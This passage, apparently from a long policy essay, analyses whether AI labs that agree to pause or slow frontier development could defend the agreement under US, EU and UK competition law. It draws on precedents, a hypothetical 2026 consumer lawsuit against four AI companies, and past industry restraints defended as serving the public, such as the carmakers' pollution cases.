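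The Apple ruling is a useful precedent for a lab that imposes safeguards on its own customers, but much less useful for four labs acting together. Apple's customers could buy a more open phone from someone else, so its restriction added to their choices. If all the leading labs adopt the same pause, customers who would prefer the earlier and riskier agent cannot get it from any of them. In the example, the customers' own gain from greater safety is only a quarter of their loss from the delay.

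The labs have a better argument where customers may not know how safe an agent is. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a dental association's limits on advertisements about discounts and quality. Five of the nine justices thought the lower court had condemned the limits too quickly, because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's claims and the limits might have made the market work better. The analogy with AI agents supports an agreement to publish test results in a common format, or to stop calling an agent safe before anyone has tested it. It gives much less support to an agreement to keep the agent off the market, since buyers with good information could decide for themselves.

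Courts have sometimes gone further and treated a social aim as a benefit to buyers. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the government challenged an agreement among leading universities to award financial aid only according to need and to coordinate their offers to students admitted by more than one of them. MIT, the only university that had not settled, argued that the agreement let more poor students attend. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia told the trial judge to give that argument a full hearing. But poor students are among a university's customers, so the case offers less support for a pause that mainly benefits people who are not customers, particularly since the Supreme Court refused special treatment for higher education in *Alston*.

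The last possibility is that the market could not exist without the agreement. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers licensed their songs together for a single fee. This was literally price fixing, but the Court declined to apply the per se rule because a licence covering all the songs was a product that no composer could sell alone.

For AI agents, the argument would be that a disaster could destroy the market by leading governments to ban agents or customers to abandon them. Suppose agents will be worth $300 billion to their users over the next few years, and the pause reduces the chance of a ban by one percentage point. Customers then gain another $3 billion, and the pause is worth $1.5 billion to customers alone. The threat of a public reaction thus turns some of the harm to outsiders into a loss that an antitrust court can recognise.

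This is probably the most inventive defence of a pause, but it would be difficult to win with. Companies already sell AI agents without such an agreement, so the market can exist without one. The one-point estimate would be very hard to prove. The engineers could also have made the same argument, since a series of bridge collapses would have hurt their business too. A judge might well conclude that the labs were restating the *Professional Engineers* argument.

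### Felstead's grading of pausing schemes

In coordinated pausing, when a model fails a safety test, other labs stop similar work. Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit to pausing.

| Version | Who promises what | Felstead's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because Section 1 requires an agreement |
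| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still reduces another's output |
| Formal agreement | The labs promise one another to stop | Significantly higher risk, because a court might apply the per se rule |
| Statute | Nobody promises anything; the law requires every lab to stop | The antitrust problem largely disappears |

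The auditor does not remove the risk that a court will find an agreement among the labs. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a group of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to make competing cinemas charge higher prices for older films. Every distributor could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer an agreement among them, even without proof that they had discussed the plan with one another. If each lab signs with the auditor only because it knows that its rivals are signing too, a court could draw the same inference.

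The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to attack in court. Suppose a lab could earn an extra $1 billion by secretly continuing its work during a pause. If the auditor has a 50% chance of catching the lab, the penalty has to be more than $2 billion to deter it. The labs therefore need inspections, a rule for when work must stop, and a large penalty, and they would want all of it in writing. Plaintiffs would then have a signed contract as evidence, whereas in most cartel cases they have to infer an agreement from hints and suspicious timing.

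The penalty might not be enforceable. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a company may defend itself against a breach of contract claim by showing that its promise was illegal under antitrust law. So if the pause agreement is illegal, a lab that broke it could refuse to pay the $2 billion, while the labs that kept to it would be exposed to antitrust lawsuits.

The labs could reduce their legal risk by having evaluators publish what each lab was doing, then each deciding alone whether to slow down. This would be much safer because no lab would have promised anything to a rival. But it would also restrain them less, because a lab that went ahead would owe no penalty. And if the labs had designed the reports to help them coordinate, a court might treat the exchange of information as evidence of an agreement.

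Felstead thinks legal uncertainty discourages labs even from agreements that a court might eventually uphold. A successful private plaintiff recovers three times its loss (treble damages). If customers claim $1 billion in losses and a lab's lawyers see a 20% chance of losing, the expected bill is $600 million before legal fees. The lab would bear that cost, while most of the benefit of the pause would go to outsiders.

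A sympathetic administration could not remove this risk by promising not to sue. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can bring their own cases and do not have to follow federal policy. The current federal authorities are not especially sympathetic anyway. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

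### Buist v. Anthropic

The four consumers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google filed their complaint on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of these services. Stan reports that they are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

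The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly than they otherwise would have. They argue that the slowdown harms subscribers because a subscription includes access to better models as they arrive. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that none of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment the day after the filing. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* noted that the plaintiffs had not proved their allegations in court.

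The theory of harm is simple, but the amount would be hard to prove. Suppose the alleged agreement made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of ten million subscribers. After a year their loss would be $120 million, and treble damages would be $360 million. To prove the $1 figure, the plaintiffs would have to show which models the companies would have released without the agreement, and what those models would have been worth. They filed only six days after the statements they mainly rely on, so subscribers had little time to lose anything. An injunction is a more natural remedy this early, since a plaintiff can get one by showing a threat of future loss.

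These plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than the secret emails and meetings that are the usual evidence in a conspiracy case. Stan quotes them as saying that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's statement three days later about several weeks of joint safety work as confirmation.

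A public agreement can still be illegal, and *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because it shows that rivals can accept an invitation by acting on it. But the executives endorsed a goal without promising any particular action. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Public praise for an idea goes somewhat beyond parallel behaviour, but it falls far short of a commitment to a slower rate. Lehane's statement is better evidence that the companies were in contact, although they could have spent those weeks on tests and security without discussing pace.

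In a comparable case, airline passengers alleged that Delta and AirTran had used public statements, including calls with investors, to coordinate new fees for checked bags. A federal judge in Atlanta let the case proceed in 2010 but later ruled for the airlines without a trial. The passengers could at least point to fees that both airlines had introduced. The AI plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could find a model that one of the companies delayed because the others had agreed to wait.

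### What the plaintiffs make of the request for a waiver

Amodei had written that the government might need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs answer that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has required the companies to slow down. Stan reports that they also present the request itself as a sign that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without an exemption as a sign of intent.

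The inference from the waiver is weak. Careful companies ask about the law when it is uncertain, and the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted disagree on what it permits here. A company that asks for permission to hold a conversation may also be waiting for the answer before holding it. OpenAI's decision to go ahead is better evidence of the company's state of mind, but Altman was speaking of work to give people confidence in safety, and much of that work may need no exemption.

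The plaintiffs' argument could also discourage companies from consulting the government. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. If courts treated every such request as evidence of guilt, a company with doubts about a safety agreement would do better not to raise them with the government. The plaintiffs told the court that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, so the dispute is over what the companies may do before they get either. Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a law that would limit competition.

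According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to share them, and told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Open Magazine says the plaintiffs' position is that governments should set binding safety rules.

This is a sensible way to bring the case. Under *Professional Engineers*, the plaintiffs don't have to show that AI is safe, and a long argument about its dangers would probably help the defendants. This approach also makes the lawsuit an unusually direct test of whether safety is a defence. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, the companies can't win merely by showing that they were sincere, or even right about the danger. They would have to show that slower progress was good for subscribers, or persuade the court to distinguish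 AI from the other dangerous products for which the Supreme Court refused to make an exception.

The White House accord is voluntary and came eleven days after the plaintiffs sued, so the companies could hardly use it to argue that the government had ordered them to slow down. An injunction against coordinating would still leave each company free to slow down alone.

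## How European and British law weigh benefits to outsiders

European law is more open than American law to a safety defence. It has a written exception for agreements that do enough good, so the four labs could admit that their six-month pause restricts competition and still argue that it is lawful.

The labs would be subject to these rules even though they are American. In *AI & Antitrust* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield explain that EU competition law applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect trade in the EU. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

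Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Price fixing and limits on output are standard examples. For other agreements, an authority has to examine the effects. This distinction resembles the American one between the per se rule and the rule of reason, except that a company may in theory defend even a restriction by object. Hua and Belfield warn that doing so tends to be difficult.

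The defence is in Article 101(3). The companies have to prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Whether outsiders count depends mostly on how the law defines "consumers". In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission defines them as the direct and indirect customers for the products concerned, and requires that these customers be no worse off overall. The six-month pause leaves customers $1.5 billion worse off, so the labs need to show at least $1.5 billion in further benefits to those customers.

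### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013 Dutch poultry producers and supermarkets planned an agreement, called the Chicken of Tomorrow, to improve the lives of the chickens they sold. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) had to decide whether shoppers would get a fair share of the benefit. Most of it would have gone to the chickens, which are clearly outsiders to the market.

The ACM measured how much shoppers would pay for better chicken welfare. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing Sustainability* (2015) describes a survey that asked people to choose between combinations of price and welfare. For example, one chicken might live 40 days with 21 birds to a square metre and cost €8 a kilo, while another lived 45 days with 19 birds to a square metre and cost €10. Someone who chose the second was willing to pay at least €2 a kilo more for the better conditions. From many such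 choices, the article reports, the ACM estimated that consumers would pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for everything the plan offered. The measures would have added €1.46 a kilo to costs, so shoppers would have been 64 cents a kilo worse off.

This result assumes that producers would have passed on the whole cost, which is reasonable in a competitive market. If they had passed on only half, shoppers would have paid 73 cents for something they valued at 82 cents. The ACM reported in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that shoppers would pay more for improvements to animal welfare and the environment, but not for these particular measures.

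Under this method, an outsider's welfare counts only to the extent that buyers will pay to protect it. The labs could pass if their customers would pay $1.5 billion to spare other people $6 billion of harm, or 25 cents per dollar of harm avoided. Some customers might pay that much, but one who doubts that agents are dangerous will offer nothing, even if that customer is wrong.

The ACM also questioned whether the agreement was indispensable, since supermarkets had sold more sustainable chicken for years without one. After the ACM blocked the plan in 2015, companies launched their own initiatives and the faster-growing breeds practically disappeared from the shelves, according to its *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'*. The ACM's study of supermarkets' ranges found that virtually all the chicken on sale came from better conditions than the agreement had aimed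 for. The ACM was checking its own decision, and the failed plan may have helped to prompt the initiatives, but the improvement is still good evidence that competitors did not need to bind one another. It is less reassuring about AI, because a lab that becomes careful after a catastrophe is too late, whereas chicken farming could improve over several years.

### Benefits that buyers share with everyone else

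The European Commission now also accepts collective benefits, which reach a wider section of society than the buyers and do not depend on whether buyers care about them. Companies may count the part that falls on their own customers, if those customers are among the people who benefit or substantially overlap with them. The Commission's example is drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel and also breathe the cleaner air. By contrast, Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton do not usually live where the cotton grows, so the cleaner land and water there count only if buyers are willing to pay for them.

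Critics of the 2022 draft wanted the Commission to treat benefits to outsiders more generously. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the horizontal guidelines* (2023), the Commission did not give in, and benefits to people outside the market still do not count by themselves.

The labs' $6 billion was harm to people who never buy an agent, so none of it counts. But customers are bystanders too, because an agent that somebody else bought can attack their bank. Suppose customers make up a fraction c of the people at risk, and everyone faces the same risk. If everybody else avoids $6 billion of harm, customers avoid

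6c / (1 − c)

billion dollars. This covers the missing $1.5 billion when c is 0.2. The pause would therefore give customers a fair share if at least one in five of the people at risk bought an agent. If only one in seven did, customers would avoid $1 billion of harm as bystanders and still be $0.5 billion short.

The Commission's definition of consumers may help the labs because it includes indirect customers. If a bank uses agents to serve its depositors, the depositors count too. That could bring the fraction well above one in five, although the labs would also have to count anything these people lose from the delay. But the Commission says that a substantial overlap is less likely when a benefit is spread over a large section of society. That concern is sensible for a niche product, but it is a weak objection when most people use the product, directly or through a business.

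### Britain's exception for the climate

British law has a very similar prohibition and exemption. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *Green agreements guidance*, published in October 2023, explains how they apply to environmental agreements. Companies normally have to show that an agreement's benefits to buyers outweigh the harm to them. If the agreement helps to combat climate change, however, the CMA may consider the benefits to all UK consumers.

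In the fuller text, quoted by the law firm Fieldfisher, the CMA says it will consider the "totality" of those benefits. Its reason was the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change", according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes final Green Agreements Guidance*.

The next table applies each method to the six-month pause. It assumes that everyone affected lives in the same jurisdiction and that one in seven is a customer. The delay costs customers $2 billion in every row.

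| What counts | Benefit | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer agents for customers | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| The same, plus customers' share of the collective benefit (EU method) | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Benefits to everyone (UK method for climate agreements) | $7.5 billion | +$5.5 billion |

The labs can't use the exception in the last row, because AI safety has nothing to do with the climate. They could argue that the harms from AI are exceptional too, which is a fair argument for a new exception if the danger is as great as they believe. But an authority can check a claim about tonnes of carbon dioxide much more easily than one about the probability of a disaster.

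Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* notes that the EU's chapter is stricter on climate than the British guidance but covers more subjects. The EU's chapter includes social aims such as human rights and resilient infrastructure. AI safety is not on the Commission's list, but the list is open-ended, and an agreement to stop agents from attacking hospitals might well qualify.

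The British position had not changed by early 2026. The CMA's January page, *Working with other businesses on environmental sustainability initiatives* (2026), still refers companies to the 2023 guidance. The CMA had also given companies informal guidance on particular plans four times by the time of Macfarlanes' *Narrowing the LENs*. According to Travers Smith, it first used the climate exception for a proposal from the conservation charity WWF-UK. Under the proposal, as Ashurst describes it, supermarkets would jointly commit to cutting greenhouse gases in their supply chains.

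### Public aims outside the exemption

Some restraints are lawful without meeting the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule limited competition, but the Court held that it did not breach Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court took the same approach to anti-doping rules that two banned swimmers had challenged. Under this approach, a restriction could fall outside the prohibition if it was inherent in the pursuit of a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim.

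This approach would suit the labs well, because they would not have to show that their customers were better off. It also differs from *Professional Engineers*, in which the US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition endangered the public. But Hua and Belfield note that the agreement in *Wouters* had a public law character. The Dutch bar was regulating a profession under powers from the state, and AI labs have no such role.

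On 21 December 2023 the Court narrowed the approach further. *European Superleague Company* concerned football rules that required new competitions to get approval from the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA, and threatened sanctions against clubs and players who joined unapproved ones. In that case and a speed skating case decided the same day, the Court ruled that a restriction of competition by object can't be justified under the *Wouters* line of cases. Anyone defending such a restriction has to show that it satisfies Article 101(3).

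The labs' chances therefore depend on how a court classifies the pause. An agreement to withhold a product looks like a restriction by object, which would rule out *Wouters*. An agreement to use a common safety test would have a better chance. Six months before the ruling, the European Commission's guidelines cited the older cases without excluding restrictions by object, so a lab that relied only on the guidelines would overestimate its chances.

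### Hua and Belfield on cooperation between AI developers

Hua and Belfield studied fourteen forms of cooperation. One, which they call the Assist Clause, is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success and to help it instead. According to OpenAI's charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI may lawfully make that promise alone. But if its rivals published matching promises, the Commission could treat the exchange as an agreement, and the companies would be in breach even if they never acted on it. Hua and Belfield compare this with a 2016 case in which the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken the rules by publicly announcing future price increases. They advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause.

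Amodei's September essay and the other lab heads' replies were riskier by this standard. But the lab heads did not name a rate, whereas the shipping lines had announced specific price increases.

Carrying out the clause could be a separate breach, because a trailing lab that joined the leader's research would be entering a research and development agreement with it. The EU automatically exempts many such agreements, but the rules in force in 2021 excluded those that limited output, and capped the partners' combined share of existing technology markets at 25%. Leading labs could easily exceed that cap, and would then have to satisfy the four conditions. Hua and Belfield expect trouble with the evidence, because the labs would need to prove that racing makes AI less safe, whereas the general presumption in competition law is that rivalry makes products better. The model by Armstrong and colleagues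 shows how a race could reduce safety, but it contains no data from real labs.

Hua and Belfield also describe a "catch-22" in which an agreement is more likely to be lawful if plenty of capable rivals stay outside it, but those rivals keep the race going. They advise each lab to commit and act alone if possible, for instance by moving its own researchers to safety work. They advise labs that have to cooperate to start early, leave some viable competition, and keep the trailing lab's research going in a related area such as safety. They also recommend that these labs combine complementary skills, because the resulting cost savings are easier to prove than gains in safety.

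Much of this advice is practical, but it fits the Assist Clause badly. The clause applies only late, when one project is close to success. Leaving viable rivals outside also allows for a maverick that does not care about safety. Hua and Belfield partly acknowledge this when they say their advice runs against the clause's main objective.

They are less worried about the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as $1 trillion. A company can make that commitment to a charitable trust. If rivals instead make it to one another, they might hold back sales to stay under the threshold, but a levy that applies only to the excess and rises in steps would reduce that risk.

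### The four conditions applied to a pause

The labs could first argue that the pause is not a restriction by object. The European Commission says it will examine an agreement's effects if the companies show that the agreement's main object is sustainability and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature. A sincere safety motive could therefore help the labs more before the Commission than in an American court. Claiming a safety purpose would not help if the labs were using it to disguise a limit on output or innovation.

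The Commission also offers a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards that meet six conditions, including open participation and freedom for outsiders to ignore the standard. The pause would not qualify, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit the members' output of the product. The four labs also could not agree to pressure a fifth into keeping its agent off the market, because the Commission treats such direct pressure as a restriction by object. It treats agreements to develop technology no further than the law requires in the same way, and gives the EU car emissions cartel as an example. A maverick that stays outside a private safety standard thus has considerable protection in Europe, whether or not its product is safe.

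To show a real benefit, the labs would have to explain how six months of delay makes agents safer, and estimate by how much. Test results and a list of planned repairs would be better evidence than a general fear of disaster. The Commission gives particular weight to reports from public authorities and recognised academic organisations. It can also accept evidence without numbers if that evidence shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to customers. The labs could probably meet this condition for a pause after a failed test, but would find it hard to do so for a general slowdown.

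A fixed six-month pause would most likely fail the indispensability test, since the labs could share repairs without agreeing on a release date. The labs might reply that any lab that pauses alone loses sales to the others. The Commission accepts that a "first mover disadvantage" can justify cooperation, so the labs would have a serious argument for some agreement, though not for a fixed period. The Commission also says that companies do not need an agreement to do what the law already requires them to do individually. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the labs would have to show that a pause achieved substantially more than the Act does.

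A promise to release each agent as soon as it passes an open test would be easier to defend than a six-month delay. If repairs take one month, customers gain more than they lose, so they get a fair share even without counting the benefit to bystanders. To justify a six-month delay, the labs would have to prove both the size of the disaster risk and the overlap between their customers and its victims, and they might lack the evidence even if they were right about both.

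The requirement not to eliminate competition is less of an obstacle than it was when Hua and Belfield wrote. Under the 2023 guidelines, an agreement can cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price. The Commission also tolerates a temporary loss of competition that has no effect afterwards. Labs that held back one type of agent for a few months while competing on everything else could probably satisfy the requirement. An open-ended limit on the pace of frontier AI would be harder to defend, because the labs compete in large part on the quality of their models.

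If the pause failed these conditions, the labs would be liable even if a government had known about, encouraged or approved the agreement. They would escape liability if public authorities had required them to make it. An unlawful agreement is also void under EU law, so a lab that left the pause early would not be liable to the others for breach.

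## Past industry restraints defended as serving the public

American judges and European officials are wary of rivals who say they limit competition for the public's good. Some past restraints justify that wariness, because the companies were avoiding competition that would have made people safer. A few others probably did benefit the public.

The cases here are a selection and cannot show how often companies abuse a public purpose. Court records are not a reliable guide either. Suppose companies make 100 safety agreements, and 10 of them hide another purpose. If half of those 10 but only 5% of the honest agreements end up in court, judges see about five of each, and someone who read only the case reports would think that half of all safety agreements were dishonest. Court records can also understate the abuse, because a cartel that nobody discovers never reaches a court.

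### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested people can end up supporting the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it because they wanted people to drink less. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet, and a politician could please both by repeating the Baptists' respectable argument.

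But Baptists would be glad if the police stopped all Sunday sales, while bootleggers want them to stop only the shops. The details of a rule are therefore often better evidence of who shaped it than the speeches in its favour. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler had described a modern example two years earlier, in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. Power stations could cut sulphur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Federal rules instead pushed new power stations to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups got a rule that sounded strict, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal kept their customers.

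The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase to AI in 2023, calling people who fear the technology the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in the argument too. One person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Amodei may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also run a company that would keep its lead if all companies faced the same limit on how fast they could develop AI. A rule can be good even if bootleggers like it, since a ban on Sunday liquor sales might reduce drunkenness even as it enriches them.

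### The American carmakers and smog

American carmakers agreed in 1953 to research air pollution together. They said publicly that pooling their work might help them find a remedy sooner. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the federal government had encouraged them to cooperate. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold back pollution control.

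One allegation concerned a simple device that feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost buyers $5 to $10, and the companies fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models. The department said they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. Americans were buying roughly 7 million new cars a year, so the delay would have saved the industry and its customers $35 million to $70 million and exposed the public to more fumes.

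The carmakers needed an agreement to wait because, once one company had fitted the device, the others could no longer tell regulators that it was impractical. Fitting it early would have won a company few customers, since the buyer pays for the device while the whole city gets the cleaner air.

Firms outside the industry put that kind of pressure on the carmakers over exhaust controls. According to the suit, car executives falsely claimed it would be "technologically impossible" to fit new controls to all 1966 models, and gave way only because outside companies had developed similar devices. California law made such controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two, and in 1964 the state approved four from outside firms. Time reported that Detroit rejected the systems of two outside developers, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and used its own, so a safety entrant can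 change an industry even if the industry doesn't buy its product.

The carmakers denied everything, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The two sides settled in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that both accept. Several states and cities objected because they wanted to claim treble damages, which would have been easier with a judgment or an admission of liability. The court approved the decree without either but ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that claimants could seek it by subpoena.

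The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The decree left the allegations unproved. The Pop History Dig, a popular history site, notes that few advances in pollution control reached new cars between 1953 and 1969. That fits the government's account, but one would also expect it if customers would not pay for cleaner air.

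### The German carmakers and AdBlue

The evidence is much firmer in a European case, because the companies admitted what they had done. Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by spraying it with AdBlue, a urea solution that helps break down nitrogen oxides. More thorough cleaning uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Suppose a car has a 16-litre tank and its driver expects to refill it only every 16,000 kilometres. The car can then use only one litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if using two would make its exhaust much cleaner.

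Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of the tanks and the distance between refills. Each could therefore be fairly confident that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, as La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* reported. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said the companies had the technology to reduce emissions below the legal limit and had colluded to limit its use, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

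DieselNet notes that the Commission had never condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Because this legal theory was new, the Commission cut the fines by 20%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. It also dropped an accusation about filters for petrol engines, for lack of evidence.

The companies had good reasons to cooperate on some things, since every driver needed a suitable fluid and somewhere to buy it. On the day of the decision, the head of the European Commission's competition department sent a letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), listing joint work that the department saw no reason to take action against. The letter is unusually useful because the same companies cooperated in both harmless and harmful ways in the same years, on the same technology.

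| What the carmakers did together | The Commission's view | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinated tank sizes and refill distances | Illegal | It limited cleaning beyond the legal minimum and reduced buyers' choice |
| Standardised the opening for refilling the tank | No reason to pursue | Any bottle or pump would fit, with no apparent effect on cleaning |
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | No reason to pursue | Each company set the data for its own cars |
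| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | No reason to pursue | Each company could demand more |
| Planned a refilling network | No reason to pursue | Drivers needed one, and the companies shared only anonymous, aggregated data on demand |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | No reason to pursue | They must not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market |

The last row is more lenient than the American decree, which limited the carmakers' ability to present a joint position to regulators. That restriction makes sense as a response to the claim that executives had misled regulators about what was possible.

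In both countries the coordination held back safety, so a maverick would have helped the public. But no company broke the German cartel by selling a cleaner car. Daimler confessed and was rewarded under the Commission's leniency policy, which gives a cartel member a reason to come forward even when its customers would not reward it for competing.

### Steel conduit against plastic

A restraint can also keep a product off the market in the name of safety, and the danger may be real even if the companies behind the restraint have other motives. Electricians run wires through tubes called conduit, which were traditionally made of steel. In the late 1970s Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, wanted the National Electrical Code to allow its plastic conduit too. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the code, but so many states and cities adopt it as law that Carlon could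 not sell plastic conduit in most of the country unless the code allowed it.

One of the association's expert panels approved the conduit, but the final decision rested with a vote at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with others in the steel business to pack the meeting. Allied alone signed up 155 new members, including employees, sales agents and a sales director's wife, and paid their dues and expenses. The steel side brought 230 votes in all, enough to defeat the conduit by 394 to 390.

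The jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process and awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which antitrust law trebles to $11.4 million. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied had followed the association's rules, but the Court held that this was not enough. A private standard can be good for competition only if safeguards stop members with a financial interest from biasing it.

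Allied also had a serious safety argument. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that both lower courts had found scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire. The association's directors still had doubts about safety when they rejected Carlon's last appeal. In 1984 the code finally allowed the conduit, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

The steel companies' votes kept plastic out of both tall buildings and houses for three more years. If the 1984 rule was right, the companies were right about the fire risk in tall buildings but wrong about houses, where the delay protected steel sales without protecting anyone from fire. They could have campaigned lawfully on the evidence. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed in the appeals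 court, said that presenting accurate technical information about a rival product's safety problems would generally be legal.

### The universities' exemption

Companies that want to cooperate without this legal risk can ask Congress for an exemption. Leading universities got one for financial aid after the government challenged their earlier agreement in the *Brown University* case. Section 568 of a 1994 statute let them agree on common principles for deciding how much aid a student needed. The public justification was that universities would otherwise bid against each other for the most sought-after students, leaving less money for other students who were poor.

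According to Higher Ed Dive, the exemption required the universities to practise need-blind admissions, which means admitting students without considering whether they can pay. A university that admits applicants because they are rich can spend less on aid, so an agreement on aid would protect its budget more than its poor students.

In 2022 students sued 17 universities that had belonged to the 568 Presidents Group, the body that ran the arrangement. They alleged that the group had held down aid for twenty years and that some members favoured the children of wealthy donors. The exemption expired that September, and the group dissolved soon afterwards. Twelve universities have since settled for a total of about $320 million, according to WHYY's *2 more universities to pay $35.2M to settle allegations*. The class includes about 200,000 people, so this comes to roughly $1,600 each before legal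 fees. The settlements do not prove the claims, and Brown University (2024), which paid $19.5 million, maintained that the claims had no merit and said it wanted to avoid the distraction of a long case.

Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and Penn have not settled. In January 2026 Judge Matthew Kennelly refused to end the case without a trial. Several of the five said their own admissions were need-blind, but Kennelly had already ruled that this did not matter if any other member considered need. Beecher Local's *Elite private colleges can’t cap off price-fixing collusion class action* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that the exemption "protects agreements, not individual universities". An appeals court agreed in August to review whether the students may sue as a class, which delayed a trial planned for November. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Litigation drags on in $2 billion price-fixing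 lawsuit against Penn* (2026) puts the universities' possible liability at about $2 billion.

Under Kennelly's reading, a shared exemption is easy to lose. If each of 17 universities had an independent 95% chance of being fully need-blind, there would be only a 42% chance that all of them were. A need-blind university could lose its protection because of what another university's admissions office did, and it had no good way of checking.

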